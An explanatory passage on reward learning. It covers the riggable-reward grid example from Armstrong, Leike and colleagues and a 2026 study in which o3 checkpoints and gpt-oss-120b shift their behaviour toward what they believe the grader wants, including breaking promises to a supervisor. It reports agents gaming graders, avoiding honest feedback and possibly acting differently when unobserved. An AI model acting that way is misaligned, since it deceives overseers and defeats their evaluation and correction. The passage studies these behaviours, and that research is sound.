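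*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up learning. In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Reward is easier to earn as a banker, so a child who knows that only the mother will say "banker" has a reason to ask her instead of the father.

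The researchers modeled this as a small grid. Money is worth 10 if the agent should be a banker, and a stethoscope is worth 1 if it should be a doctor. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The agent learns the correct career from the first parent it visits, and until then it treats both careers as equally likely. The researchers took the mother's answer as the true one.

| Parents' answers | What the agent learned to do | Return by its own count | True return | Best result with the remedy |
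|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the agent wastes four steps getting an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids asking because an honest answer would make the money worthless. If it stays uncertain, it can count half of the money's value, which is 5, minus 0.1 for the step. The third process is not riggable, since either parent is equally likely to give either answer, but the agent can still choose the wrong person to ask.

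The remedy is to define the correct reward as the one the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed policy, which in this example is to go straight to the mother. The agent then cannot change the goal by visiting someone else. But designers have to specify this policy in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

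This analysis applies to agents whose goal includes the reward function they will eventually learn. Christiano and colleagues' agent maximised the current model's predictions, so it had no such direct incentive. An agent can still learn to avoid judgement without planning to change its goal, as Composer did, because training reinforces any behaviour that escapes a penalty.

### Learning what the grader wants

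An agent may also learn to predict its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and aim for a high score instead of what users or developers want. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both aims produce the same actions, so an operator cannot tell which aim the agent has. This resembles Everitt and colleagues' corrupted-reward theorem, in which an agent cannot tell which of two worlds it is in.

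*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates them by training two copies of a language model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour. They did not state the grader's preference in the instructions, because a model might recognise the test and act accordingly.

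One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing its work. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from two points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader described as rewarding completion | Grader described as rewarding honesty | Difference |
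|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model broke its promise far more often when it believed the grader wanted the task finished than when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If an operator had tested these models only with a grader that the models believed rewarded honesty, the later one would have looked more honest.

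Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to follow the grader's preferred programming style grew during training. When the documents instead described a conflict between non-graders, such as users and developers, the models' preference for one over the other changed comparatively little, so the later model was not simply more easily influenced by documents. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and the results do not show how the released o3 behaves after safety training.

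Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version trained to cheat.

More feedback may not correct this tendency. If developers penalise a model for breaking promises, it may learn to value keeping them, or only that this grader penalises breaking them. The model earns the same reward either way until it believes nobody is grading it or expects the grader to reward something else.
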